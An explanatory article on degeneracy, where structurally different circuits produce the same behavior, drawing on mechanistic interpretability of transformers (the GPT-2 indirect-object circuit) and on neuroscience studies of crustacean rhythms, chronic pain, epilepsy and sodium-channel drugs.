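# Degenerate Circuits and the Search for a Single Mechanism behind Model Behavior

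## What is a degenerate circuit?

In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different parts of a system can do the same job. The term doesn't imply decline or defect. The standard reference is a 2001 review by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, which collects examples from across biology. Since 2025, researchers studying the inner workings of artificial neural networks have found a similar pattern, in which several different parts of one trained network can each account for the same behavior. They call each such part a circuit. When a behavior has several structurally different circuits, those circuits are degenerate.

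### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score, called the logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. The model computes these scores through a great many multiplications and additions with numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and they then stay fixed. A person learns almost nothing by reading through them. Researchers therefore turn to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand.

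Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions, so that a name early in a sentence can affect the prediction at the end. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Both kinds add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. The running total is the residual stream. With normalization and constant terms left out, one layer does this:

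x_next = x + Σ head(x) + MLP(x′)

Here the sum runs over the layer's heads, and x′ is the stream after the heads have added their contributions. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final state is the starting vector plus one contribution from each head and each MLP block, and any component can read what any earlier one wrote. Researchers can therefore treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. Much of the evidence about circuits comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the edge densities reported in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) imply that its graph has roughly 32,500 edges.

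Much of that evidence also comes from a single task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". They measured success by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

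Wang and colleagues then looked for the part of the graph responsible for this behavior and found 26 attention heads. Their account has three main steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Another group carries that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. A subgraph of this kind, with a behavior assigned to it, is a circuit. There are other ways to describe how a network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes studies from the 1990s that modeled recurrent networks as machines stepping through a finite set of states.

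### How researchers test a circuit

The basic experiment is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and checking how the output changes. The contribution has to be replaced with something, and zero can cause problems because later components may rely on the average value being there. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used an average taken over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that the head is handling a name but erases which name occurred twice.

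Activation patching is a finer tool. It takes three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on the original sentence, with all internal values saved.
2. A corrupt run on a sentence that lacks the crucial information, say "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Carol gave a drink to".
3. A run on one of the two sentences in which the researcher overwrites one component's value with its value from the other run.

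The third run can test necessity by putting a corrupt value into the clean run. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the component was necessary. It can also test sufficiency by putting a clean value into the corrupt run, where the component's output is sufficient if it restores the preference. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit a search finds, even for the same model and task.

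Researchers usually score a whole circuit by its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and compare what is left with the full model. The 26 heads recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A high score means the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, researchers ablate the circuit and leave everything else running.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes circuit discovery as a search for components that are "necessary and/or sufficient" for a behavior. Wang and colleagues give a toy case that shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model runs two separate circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit is sufficient, but neither is necessary. A researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness and have no sign of the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test,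 which knocks out the same components in the circuit and in the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. In the toy case, knocking out the known circuit leaves nothing of it, but the full model still works because it has the second circuit. Their own IOI circuit, the best known in the field, passed this test when they chose the knockouts at random or by type of head. When they searched for the worst possible set, however, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

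Sufficiency also depends on what the rest of the model still contributes. Average values carry some information, so a circuit that works when the other edges are set to their averages may fail when they are set to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore work mainly with sheaves, a term from earlier work on circuit discovery for subgraphs that can still do the task when every other edge contributes zero. Because this standard is stricter, a sheaf is a stronger candidate for a mechanism that works on its own.

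Even a clean ablation result can show that a head matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. If removing a head ruins the IOI answer, the head might supply the name itself or only a signal that other heads use to locate it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to propose what the head does and derive a prediction from that. Wang and colleagues proposed that the name mover heads copy names, which implies that feeding a name through their weights should put the same name among the top five predictions. It did in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

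Researchers mostly compare circuits by counting the edges they share. The overlap, also called intersection over union or the Jaccard index, is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 edges each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or about 11%. This measures only which edges the circuits contain, so two circuits with no shared edges may still do the same thing in the same way.

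### Degeneracy and redundancy

The genetic code is the textbook case of degeneracy, and *Brain's Best Kept Secret* starts from it in its account of the same property in nervous systems. Cells build proteins from amino acids, and a gene specifies each amino acid with a three-letter codon. There are 64 codons and only about 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. Leucine, for example, has six, which differ in structure but yield the same product.

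Degeneracy is different from redundancy, although many writers use the words interchangeably. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two identical engines is redundant, while a boat with sails and oars is degenerate, because sails and oars have nothing in common except that they move the boat. A second engine helps if the first one breaks, but an empty fuel tank stops both. With sails and oars, the crew can row when there is no wind and sail when they are too tired to row.

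The boat also shows that degenerate parts match under some conditions and differ under others, which is the half of the definition that people tend to leave out. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, use it to distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. Redundant parts are identical in build and function, while degenerate parts respond alike only some of the time. This holds even for the genetic code. Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel reported in 2013 that environmental stress "lifts" its degeneracy in bacteria. Genes that use different codons for the same amino acid yield the same amount of protein in a well-fed cell, but different amounts when that amino acid runs short.

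In networks, two circuits have the same function only relative to a set of inputs. Both may complete every IOI sentence in a test set but differ on a sentence that no template produces. If they agree on every possible input, they are a limiting case of degeneracy. If they are also built alike, as two heads with identical weights would be, they are simply redundant. Makou and colleagues explicitly make the link to Edelman and Gally. They suggest that search methods draw from a pool of differently built but interchangeable subgraphs, and call this circuit degeneracy. Neuroscientists had long before found the same thing in living tissue, most famously in the circuits that drive the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

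Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman put a number on degeneracy in 1999. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, restate the measure. Take a system X with n parts and an output O. Inject random noise into k of the parts and measure how much of it reaches the output. The unit is mutual information, MI = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O), where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Mutual information by itself does not distinguish cause from effect; injecting the noise on one side takes care of that. Average the result over all subsets of size k. Then subtract k/n of what the whole system conveys, which is the share such a subset would have if every part made its own separate contribution. The sum of these differences is the degeneracy:

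D(X; O) = Σ [ ⟨MI(Xₖ; O)⟩ − (k/n) · MI(X; O) ], for k = 1 to n

Four light switches illustrate how D behaves. If each switch has its own lamp, any k switches convey k bits out of 4, exactly their share, and D is 0. If all four switches flip one lamp, every subset conveys the full single bit, which is well above the share of the smaller subsets, and D is 1.5. If there are two lamps, and two switches flip the first, one flips the second, and one flips both, the switches overlap in their effects but are not all copies of one another, and D rises to about 1.83. D is therefore highest when parts can stand in for one another but still have effects of their own, although pure copies also score above zero.

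The measure has had limited use in practice. Kocaoglu and Alexander tried it on random logic networks of ten nodes and found at first that cutting connections raised the score. The isolated nodes had constant outputs, and the formula does not distinguish an output that stays constant because the system is robust from one that stays constant because the system is inactive. The effect disappeared when they made every node occasionally flip at random. Size is a harder problem, because a hundred perturbed on-off nodes have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, about 10³⁰, and an accurate estimate would have to cover them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which outputs a long vector rather than a single bit. For language models, the measure therefore serves as a definition of degeneracy, while actual comparisons use edge overlap and task accuracy.

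### Many settings, many circuits, many explanations

Discussions of degeneracy in networks often conflate three claims. The first, about training, is that many settings of the weights compute the same function. The second is that a single trained network may contain several circuits for one behavior. The third, about evidence, is that several explanations can pass the same tests. Makou and colleagues, for instance, use a single sentence to attribute their results to both the many settings that yield one function and the compensating pathways inside one network. Both may well contribute, but neither implies the other, as three very small devices show.

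A network with one input and two weights in a row computes y = w₂ · w₁ · x. Weights of 2 and 3 give y = 6x, as do weights of 1 and 6 and infinitely many other pairs. Each of these networks has only one path from input to output, and therefore one circuit, and you can tell them apart by measuring the value between the two weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) covers the general case, in which many weight configurations of one architecture implement a single interpretation.

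The next example is a device made of fixed logic gates, with no weights to adjust. It has two inputs, p and q. One path computes "p and q" directly. The other computes "not (not-p or not-q)", which always gives the same result as the first. The device switches on if either path does. It has only one possible setting, but it contains two circuits with different structures. Whether it also has several valid explanations depends on the test. Each path alone passes a test of faithfulness, but only the two together pass the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, so applying that test removes the ambiguity.

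Finally, a sealed box turns 0 into 0 and 2 into 4. "It doubles the number" and "it squares the number" both fit. The box may contain a single mechanism, with no alternative settings and no second circuit. The ambiguity comes entirely from the choice of test inputs, and trying 3 would remove it.

Real networks can satisfy all three claims at once, which is why the claims are easily confused. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior without error, and also several valid interpretations of the same circuit. Having several interpretations doesn't increase the number of circuits and shows only that the tests did not single out one interpretation, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. Likewise, different weights from two training runs don't show how many circuits either network contains. And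 when a search finds two circuits in one network, the network may have two mechanisms, or the circuits may be two partial descriptions of one mechanism.

### The single-mechanism assumption

Most circuit research began from the expectation that there would be one circuit to find. Chen and colleagues call this the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis: a given function has a unique or nearly unique mechanism inside the network, and that mechanism has a privileged place in the network's structure. ("Anisotropic" means uneven across directions. Here it says that a function sits in one place and is not spread throughout.)

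Makou and colleagues find the assumption of a single circuit per task in the field's own wording. Wang and colleagues set out to identify the subgraph "responsible for completing the task". Conmy and colleagues, who automated the search in 2023, wrote of "subgraphs with distinct functionality". The survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task. Makou and colleagues also point out that researchers write about "the IOI circuit" and "the induction circuit", as if there were only one of each. They define a circuit more cautiously, as any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, which allows a task to have more than one.

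Wording alone is weak evidence of what people believe. Wang and colleagues put "a circuit" in their title, but they also devised the example of two circuits side by side and a test to detect them. Chen and colleagues have a better argument, based on how researchers grade their methods. Some benchmarks use transformers with a known algorithm built in, and score a method by how closely it recovers that one circuit. Others favor the circuit that does the task with the fewest components, as though ever smaller circuits must converge on a common core. But the two paths in the logic-gate device share no gates, even though each is minimal in the sense that losing any gate breaks it.

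Chen and colleagues describe the assumption that a behavior has only one circuit as "largely implicit", which seems right. Few papers argue for it. Researchers adopt it through routine practice, when they run a search, get one subgraph back and publish that subgraph under the name of the task.

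## What did neuroscience find when it looked for the one circuit behind a behavior?

The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells on the stomach of crabs and lobsters, gave neuroscientists an unusually good chance to find the one circuit behind a behavior. It has so few neurons that researchers can identify the same cell from one animal to the next. They have mapped the connections between these cells, and the ganglion's output is a regular rhythm that is easy to record with electrodes. The core of its wiring diagram can be drawn as three boxes and a few lines, whereas GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. If any behavior has a single correct implementation, researchers should be able to find it here.

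### The pyloric rhythm

The pyloric rhythm moves the muscles of the pylorus, the rear part of the stomach. Three groups of neurons fire bursts of electrical pulses (spikes) in a fixed order, and in lobsters the cycle repeats about every one and a half seconds.

Each cycle begins with a burst from the pacemaker, one anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons that share current directly and burst together. The pacemaker acts on a single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. The synapses, the junctions through which one cell affects another, are all inhibitory, so the pacemaker's burst silences LP and PY. When the burst ends, both rebound and fire, LP first and PY second, before the pacemaker bursts again.

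LP fires before PY because it recovers from inhibition sooner. LP receives strong inhibition from AB, whose synapses act quickly, and weak inhibition from PD, whose synapses act slowly. The strengths are reversed for PY.

The wiring diagram alone does not determine any of this. Each neuron's membrane contains several types of ion channel, which are pores that let sodium, potassium or calcium through. The most current that all the channels of one type can carry at a given voltage depends on their maximal conductance, which is one of the neuron's intrinsic conductances. The strength of a synapse is also a conductance. Conductances are roughly analogous to the weights in an artificial network, so two circuits with the same connections can behave quite differently if their conductances differ.

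### Twenty million model circuits

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested how precisely an animal has to set these numbers. They reduced the circuit to three model cells, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, joined by seven synapses. They picked five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations. Each synapse could take one of five strengths, from zero (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens (enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage), and the three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. That gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths, and 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating them all took several months on a computer cluster.

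They then applied two standards. The looser one required only the right order of bursts, with LP starting and stopping before PY and a pause after the pacemaker. About 4 million circuits, or 20%, met it. For the stricter standard, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as its period, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if all 15 of its features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

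The circuits that passed had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from absent to maximal. Only the synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in 0.1% of the working circuits. It is weak in real animals too.

A margin of two standard deviations admits any period between about 0.95 and 2.07 seconds, so the circuits may have differed inside because their rhythms differed. To check, the researchers picked three working models, one fast, one medium and one slow, and collected the circuits that came within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Within each group, most synapses still varied over the whole range, but the choice of pacemaker narrowed because the pacemaker's own speed largely sets the speed of the circuit.

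The researchers used only pacemakers that burst without input and only LP and PY cells that rebound after inhibition, with LP recovering in under 250 milliseconds and PY in 300 to 500. All the working models therefore follow the general scheme that physiologists had already worked out. The study is strong evidence that many settings can produce one behavior, but weak evidence about whether a circuit can contain several separate mechanisms, because the search could hardly have found a rhythm that worked on some other principle. Some of the working models lack a synapse that others have, so they would count as different circuits in a comparison of edges, although a physiologist would explain them in the same way.

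The models are also simplified, leaving out two cell types and treating each neuron as a single compartment with no branches. A living circuit has to keep working even when hormones and other chemicals change its channels and synapses. Prinz, Bucher and Marder acknowledged that this requirement might rule out some of the settings that passed.

Simulations can show which settings would work, but not which ones real animals use. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the parameters that matter to the circuit vary two- to sixfold from one animal to the next. Marder concludes that each animal, at any moment of its life, has its own solution that is "good enough". This is a lot of variation for a circuit whose output is so regular, but far less than the models allow, since their synapses varied by a factor of 30 or more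 even without counting the absent ones. Animals seem to use only some of the settings that would work.

### Why an average of working circuits can fail

Biologists often deal with variation by averaging. They measure each conductance in many animals and build a model from the means. This assumes that the average of several working settings will also work, which need not be true. In the small network from the previous section, which computes y = w₂ · w₁ · x, weights of 1 and 6 give y = 6x, and so do weights of 6 and 1. Averaging the two networks gives weights of 3.5 and 3.5, which produce y = 12.25x, about twice the right answer. In each original network, a large weight compensates for a small one, and averaging destroys that balance. The working pairs lie along a curve, and the midpoint between two points on a curve is usually not on it.

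In 2002, Jorge Golowasch, Mark Goldman, Larry Abbott and Eve Marder varied a model neuron's conductances at random and kept the versions that fired exactly one spike per burst. A neuron built from the average conductances of that group fired three spikes per burst.

Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, found a related problem in an extended version of the 2004 pyloric circuit model, in which all 31 conductances could vary, 24 in the membranes and seven at the synapses. They trained an artificial neural network on simulated circuits to estimate how probable each setting of the conductances was, given the features of a rhythm. When they gave it a recording from a crab, they found that many individual conductances could lie almost anywhere in the range. But when they drew each conductance independently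 from its own distribution of working values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm.

Wide ranges for individual conductances can therefore hide tight constraints on their combinations. Gonçalves and colleagues fixed 29 of the conductances and looked for values of the other two that preserved the rhythm. Only a narrow range of combinations did, and the two values often had to rise or fall together. The strongest correlations were between channels in the same neuron, and some of them agree with experiments. For example, when researchers make PD or LP neurons produce extra channels for a fast potassium current, the neurons also increase a second current that offsets the first.

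Such compensation suggests that neurons regulate their conductances. On this view, a neuron or circuit has a target level of activity and adjusts its channels until it gets there, a process biologists call homeostasis. Two animals can reach the same target with different mixtures of channels, depending on where each started, but neither mixture will be arbitrary. This would explain why animals use only part of the available space.

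Gonçalves and colleagues also found a continuous path between two distant settings that both produced the rhythm, and the rhythm barely changed along it. Moving off the path in the most sensitive directions soon ended the rhythm. At least these two settings, then, belong to one connected region, with no obvious point on the path where one mechanism stops and another begins. That makes it harder to treat every distinct setting as a distinct mechanism.

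### Hidden differences

Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can still fail in different ways. Marder's group exposed crab ganglia to changes in temperature, acidity (pH) and the concentration of potassium around the cells. The rhythm held up well in all the animals, even when the changes were large. Under extreme conditions it crashed, and Marder reports that the crashes revealed the differences in the underlying parameters. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) summarizes the heat experiments and notes that the circuit crashed differently in each preparation.

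It is hard to measure every conductance in an animal and then watch the circuit fail, so Onasch and Gjorgjieva used models of a simpler circuit, the half-center oscillator, in which two neurons inhibit each other and take turns firing. They generated 750 model neurons at random and joined them in pairs. About half of the roughly 280,000 possible pairs could alternate regularly if the synapses had suitable strengths. They selected 7,690 circuits with nearly the same output from these pairs, then raised or lowered the conductances step by step. They measured stability by how well each circuit kept its two cells half a cycle apart.

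The same change left some circuits almost untouched and badly disrupted others. Certain combinations of conductances predicted how a circuit would respond to a given change, even when the others were unknown. A well-chosen change can therefore reveal something about a circuit's conductances that its normal output does not.

Potassium has a similar effect in single model neurons. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026) tried 500 combinations of sodium, potassium and chloride conductances at 20 concentrations of potassium outside the cell, which rises during intense activity, including seizures. At any one concentration, the combinations that gave the same firing pattern formed a compact group. As potassium rose, combinations from the same group stopped firing alike. Some switched to different patterns, while others went through the same sequence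 of patterns but at different concentrations. They write that equivalence under fixed conditions "does not imply equivalent robustness".

Matching behavior under one set of conditions is therefore a poor guide to how such circuits will behave under others. Predicting that requires either measuring what is inside them or testing them under the new conditions.

### Which parameters matter

Even in a degenerate circuit, some parameters are more constrained than others. The 2004 models needed a weak synapse from LP to PY and a pacemaker of about the right speed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested such constraints more systematically, using a search algorithm to produce 100 pyloric models with similar rhythms and widely varying conductances. The researchers then altered either all the intrinsic conductances of a model or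 all its synaptic ones, each by a random amount up to a set limit. At the highest limit, a conductance could fall anywhere between zero and twice its original value. The researchers used a classifier trained on hand-labeled examples to check whether the rhythm survived.

All 100 models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their intrinsic conductances, though the size of the gap varied. This result challenges a long habit, in neuroscience and in the study of artificial networks, of looking for the important differences in connection strengths.

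Part of the gap may come from the design. Each model has 27 intrinsic conductances and only seven synaptic ones, so the intrinsic test changed almost four times as many conductances at once. But when the researchers varied conductances two at a time in two of the models, the synaptic pairs could still vary more overall, which suggests that the number of conductances doesn't fully explain the gap. The result may not apply to other circuits. The synapses in this one are all inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect once the receiving cell is close to its lowest voltage. The researchers suggest that synapses could matter more in a circuit dominated by excitation.

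Most of the detailed evidence comes from small rhythmic circuits like this one, which researchers chose because they are easy to measure. *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from larger circuits and from human cognition. In those systems it is much harder to tell when two brains are doing the same thing, and so harder to show that they do it differently.

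### Chronic pain

Degeneracy protects a behavior that the crab needs, but it can also protect unwanted ones. Neuropathic pain, which results from damage to the nervous system, is a well-studied case. It often outlasts the injury, and most drugs relieve it in only some patients.

Ratté, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Criticality and degeneracy in injury-induced changes in primary afferent excitability*, studied one cellular change behind it. Some sensory neurons in rats normally respond to a steady stimulus with a single spike, but after a nerve injury many of them fire repeatedly. Whether a neuron does so depends on the balance between currents that raise its voltage, carried mainly by sodium, and slower currents that bring it back down, carried mainly by potassium. The researchers' model predicted that as the balance shifts toward sodium, little changes until a tipping point, where the cell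 abruptly switches to repetitive firing. More sodium current, less potassium current, or a little of both could push the cell past that point.

They tested this in living neurons, using drugs to remove potassium current and a dynamic clamp to add current. A dynamic clamp uses a computer to continuously calculate the current a set of channels would pass and inject it into the cell. They began with healthy neurons that serve the skin, and none of 23 fired repetitively without intervention. Blocking potassium channels made 8 of 15 fire repetitively, and adding artificial sodium current had the same effect in 9 of 19. In eight neurons where neither change was enough, they tried both together, and seven began to fire repetitively.

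Which changes could convert a neuron depended on the cell. Adding sodium current converted 16 of 20 healthy neurons that serve muscle, but blocking potassium channels converted only 1 of 12. These neurons had less of the potassium current that the drugs block, so the drugs had less current to remove.

The researchers then tried the reverse in neurons that had become overactive after an injury. Adding potassium current restored normal firing in 10 of 10 neurons, and a drug that reduces sodium current did so in 4 of 4.

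Ratté and colleagues conclude that several different faults are each sufficient for the overactivity and that none is necessary. This follows directly from their experiments. They also argue that this degeneracy explains why drugs with a single target disappoint, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a single change corrected the overactivity every time in their experiments. Something must also undo the correction over time in patients. The researchers propose that injury may shift the neuron's homeostatic target toward overactivity, so that when a drug blocks one channel, the neuron adjusts others until the overactivity returns. That is plausible, but their experiments were too brief to test it.

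### Animals without the suspected channels

A more drastic test is to delete the suspected channels. Two sodium channels, Nav1.7 and Nav1.8, are abundant in nociceptors, the neurons that respond to harmful stimuli. Earlier work had shown that mice without Nav1.8 still develop neuropathic pain, but those mice also made more Nav1.7, which might have compensated for the loss. Nassar, Levato and colleagues therefore bred mice with no Nav1.8 at all and no Nav1.7 in the neurons that normally make Nav1.8 (*Neuropathic pain develops normally in mice lacking both Nav1.7 and Nav1.8*, 2005).

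The deletion had large effects on other kinds of pain. The mice took 15.3 seconds to pull a paw away from a heat source, compared with 6.9 for normal mice. They tolerated about three times as much pressure on the tail, and they reacted much less to the lasting phase of pain after an injection of formalin. But when the researchers tied off a spinal nerve, the mice became hypersensitive to touch within three days, to the same degree as normal mice.

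Goaillard and Dufour (2014), in *The pros and cons of degeneracy*, suggest that the neurons may have compensated for the missing sodium conductance by reducing their potassium conductance, which would leave them as close to the tipping point as before. Nobody measured that in these mice, and a simpler explanation is possible. The deletion mainly affected nociceptors, while the overactive cells that Ratté and colleagues studied were larger neurons, many of which normally carry touch signals. If those larger neurons drive the hypersensitivity, removing channels from nociceptors would make little difference, with or without compensation. The knockout shows that neither channel is necessary in the neurons that lost it, but it doesn't show whether anything had to compensate for the loss, or what did.

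*Nav1.8 and Chronic Pain* (2025), a review, describes two strains of mice with mutations that alter the Nav1.8 channel. Both strains have overactive sensory neurons and are hypersensitive to pain. Changing this one channel can therefore be enough to cause hypersensitivity, even though deleting it does not prevent hypersensitivity after nerve damage.

*Similar excitability through different sodium channels* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence that one sodium channel can take over from another. The researchers recorded from mouse nociceptors a few hours after removing them from the animal, and from others after four to seven days in a dish. The two groups needed about the same current to fire, and most cells in both fired repeatedly, but they depended on different channels. In the fresh neurons, a drug that blocks Nav1.8 stopped repetitive firing in seven of eight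 cells, while blocking Nav1.7 made almost no difference. In the cultured neurons, repetitive firing required Nav1.7 and Nav1.3, and blocking Nav1.8 had little effect.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the channels are interchangeable by swapping them. In fresh neurons, they blocked Nav1.8 with a drug and used a dynamic clamp to add artificial Nav1.7 current, which restored repetitive firing in all three cells. The reverse swap worked in all four older neurons. A similar shift occurs in live mice after inflammation, and a drug that blocks Nav1.7 relieved their pain only when the nociceptors had come to depend on that channel.

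An ablation can give opposite results in the same type of neuron on different days, and both results can be correct. The channel was necessary on one day but not on another, although the cell's behavior stayed nearly the same.

People born without working Nav1.7 feel no pain, which made the channel look like an ideal target for painkillers. But as of 2024, according to Xie and colleagues, no drug that selectively blocks it had passed the second phase of clinical trials. Degeneracy may be the reason, or the drugs may not have blocked enough of the channels. *Chasing the Wrong Door for 30 Years* (2026) puts more weight on a third explanation, which is that losing Nav1.7 from birth also raises the body's production of its own opioids. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, restores the ability to feel pain. If so, blocking the channel reproduces only part of the condition. The failure of these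 drugs is therefore poor evidence for degeneracy, since we would expect it even if no other channel could stand in for Nav1.7.

### Epilepsy and treatment by another route

*Degeneracy in epilepsy* (Stöber, Batulin and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that brain circuits can become overexcitable in many ways. Changes in several types of potassium, sodium and calcium channel can each contribute, as can weaker inhibition, stronger excitation and inflammation. In one study they discuss, researchers sequenced more than 200 ion channel genes in patients and in healthy people. The healthy people often carried mutations too, sometimes several in genes known to cause epilepsy. Stöber and colleagues take this to mean that mutations can cancel one another out, and that their combined effect depends on how close the person's circuits already were to the tipping point. They concede that much of the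 evidence is indirect, because few epilepsy researchers have set out to test for degeneracy.

If many different faults can cause overexcitability, many different treatments should be able to reduce it, and a treatment need not reverse the fault that caused it. For instance, drugs that strengthen inhibition stop many seizures regardless of what made the neurons fire together, so a doctor who prescribes one may never learn what the original fault was.

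The cause still matters in some patients, because a treatment that bypasses it works only if the parts the treatment relies on still function normally. Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, can result from a loss of sodium channels in inhibitory neurons, which then fail to restrain their neighbors. Similar symptoms can arise when excitatory neurons are too active. A drug that blocks sodium channels may help in the second case, but in the first it further weakens inhibitory neurons that are already underactive, and it can do harm. Benzodiazepines normally calm the brain by strengthening the effect of the inhibitory transmitter GABA. But in some patients the balance of chloride in the neurons has changed so much that GABA excites them, and the drug may then make seizures worse.

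Stöber and colleagues favor treatments with several targets. Goaillard and Dufour make a geometric argument for this approach in treating pain. Suppose a neuron becomes overactive when its sodium conductance exceeds its potassium conductance. Cutting sodium conductance by one unit reduces the difference by one unit. Cutting it by 0.7 and raising potassium conductance by 0.7 reduces the difference by 1.4 units. A combination can therefore have a larger effect with a smaller change to each channel. It also leaves the cell fewer ways to compensate.

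In computer models of childhood absence epilepsy, an overactive calcium channel could produce seizures, and so could weak GABA receptors. Simulated circuits with both faults needed treatment for both. Many approved epilepsy drugs act on more than one target, although this doesn't prove that is why they work. Each additional target also brings its own risk of side effects, and Stöber and colleagues say that finding combinations that do more good than harm will take much more research.

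### A test case: suzetrigine

Suzetrigine, a painkiller from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, lets researchers test some of these ideas in people because it selectively blocks a single target, Nav1.8. The animal work suggests that it should relieve pain when nociceptors depend on Nav1.8, as they do when freshly taken from a healthy mouse. It should do less where other channels have taken over or where the pain never depended on Nav1.8.

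The early results fit that pattern reasonably well. The US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain in adults. In two large trials on patients recovering from a tummy tuck or bunion surgery, it reduced pain more than a placebo did but did not outperform a standard combination of an opioid and acetaminophen. The results for chronic pain were less encouraging. In December 2024 Vertex reported a trial in people with sciatica, a form of nerve pain that runs down the leg. After 12 weeks, average pain had fallen by about two points on a ten-point scale with suzetrigine, and by almost exactly as much with placebo. An earlier trial in diabetic nerve pain also found a drop of about two points, but it had no placebo group, so it can't show how much of the drop was due to the drug.

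The sciatica result does not confirm degeneracy. Placebo responses in chronic pain trials are often large, and the response in this trial was large enough to hide a modest benefit from the drug. The trial also did not measure which sodium channels the patients' neurons were using. To show that degeneracy caused the drug to fail, researchers would have to find that the drug blocked Nav1.8 as intended, that the neurons kept firing anyway, and that blocking the channels they had switched to relieved the pain.

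## Why do many parameter settings compute the same function?

Prinz, Bucher and Marder had to simulate twenty million model circuits to learn how many settings produce a lobster's rhythm. For an artificial network, much of the corresponding result follows from the architecture and can be proved by hand. The two-weight network that computes 6x is the simplest case. Large networks have the same freedom in many more places, and the training data usually add more. However, the kinds of freedom that researchers understand best do not amount to a choice between mechanisms.

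### Exact symmetries

An MLP block contains a row of hidden units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result through its outgoing weights. Swapping two units along with all their weights only changes the order in which the next layer's inputs are summed, so the output stays the same. A row of n units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), so ten units allow 3,628,800 settings with identical outputs. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units, so its number of orderings has more than 9,000 digits.

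*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys parameter changes that leave a network's function the same, called symmetries. Some are discrete, such as reordering the units in a layer, and others are continuous. Many networks use ReLU, a function that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant term doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so each ReLU unit's weights can vary continuously without changing what the network computes. A negative factor fails because it would switch the unit on where it used to be off. Units that use tanh, an S-shaped function, can't be rescaled this way, but flipping the signs of all a unit's weights and its constant term changes nothing.

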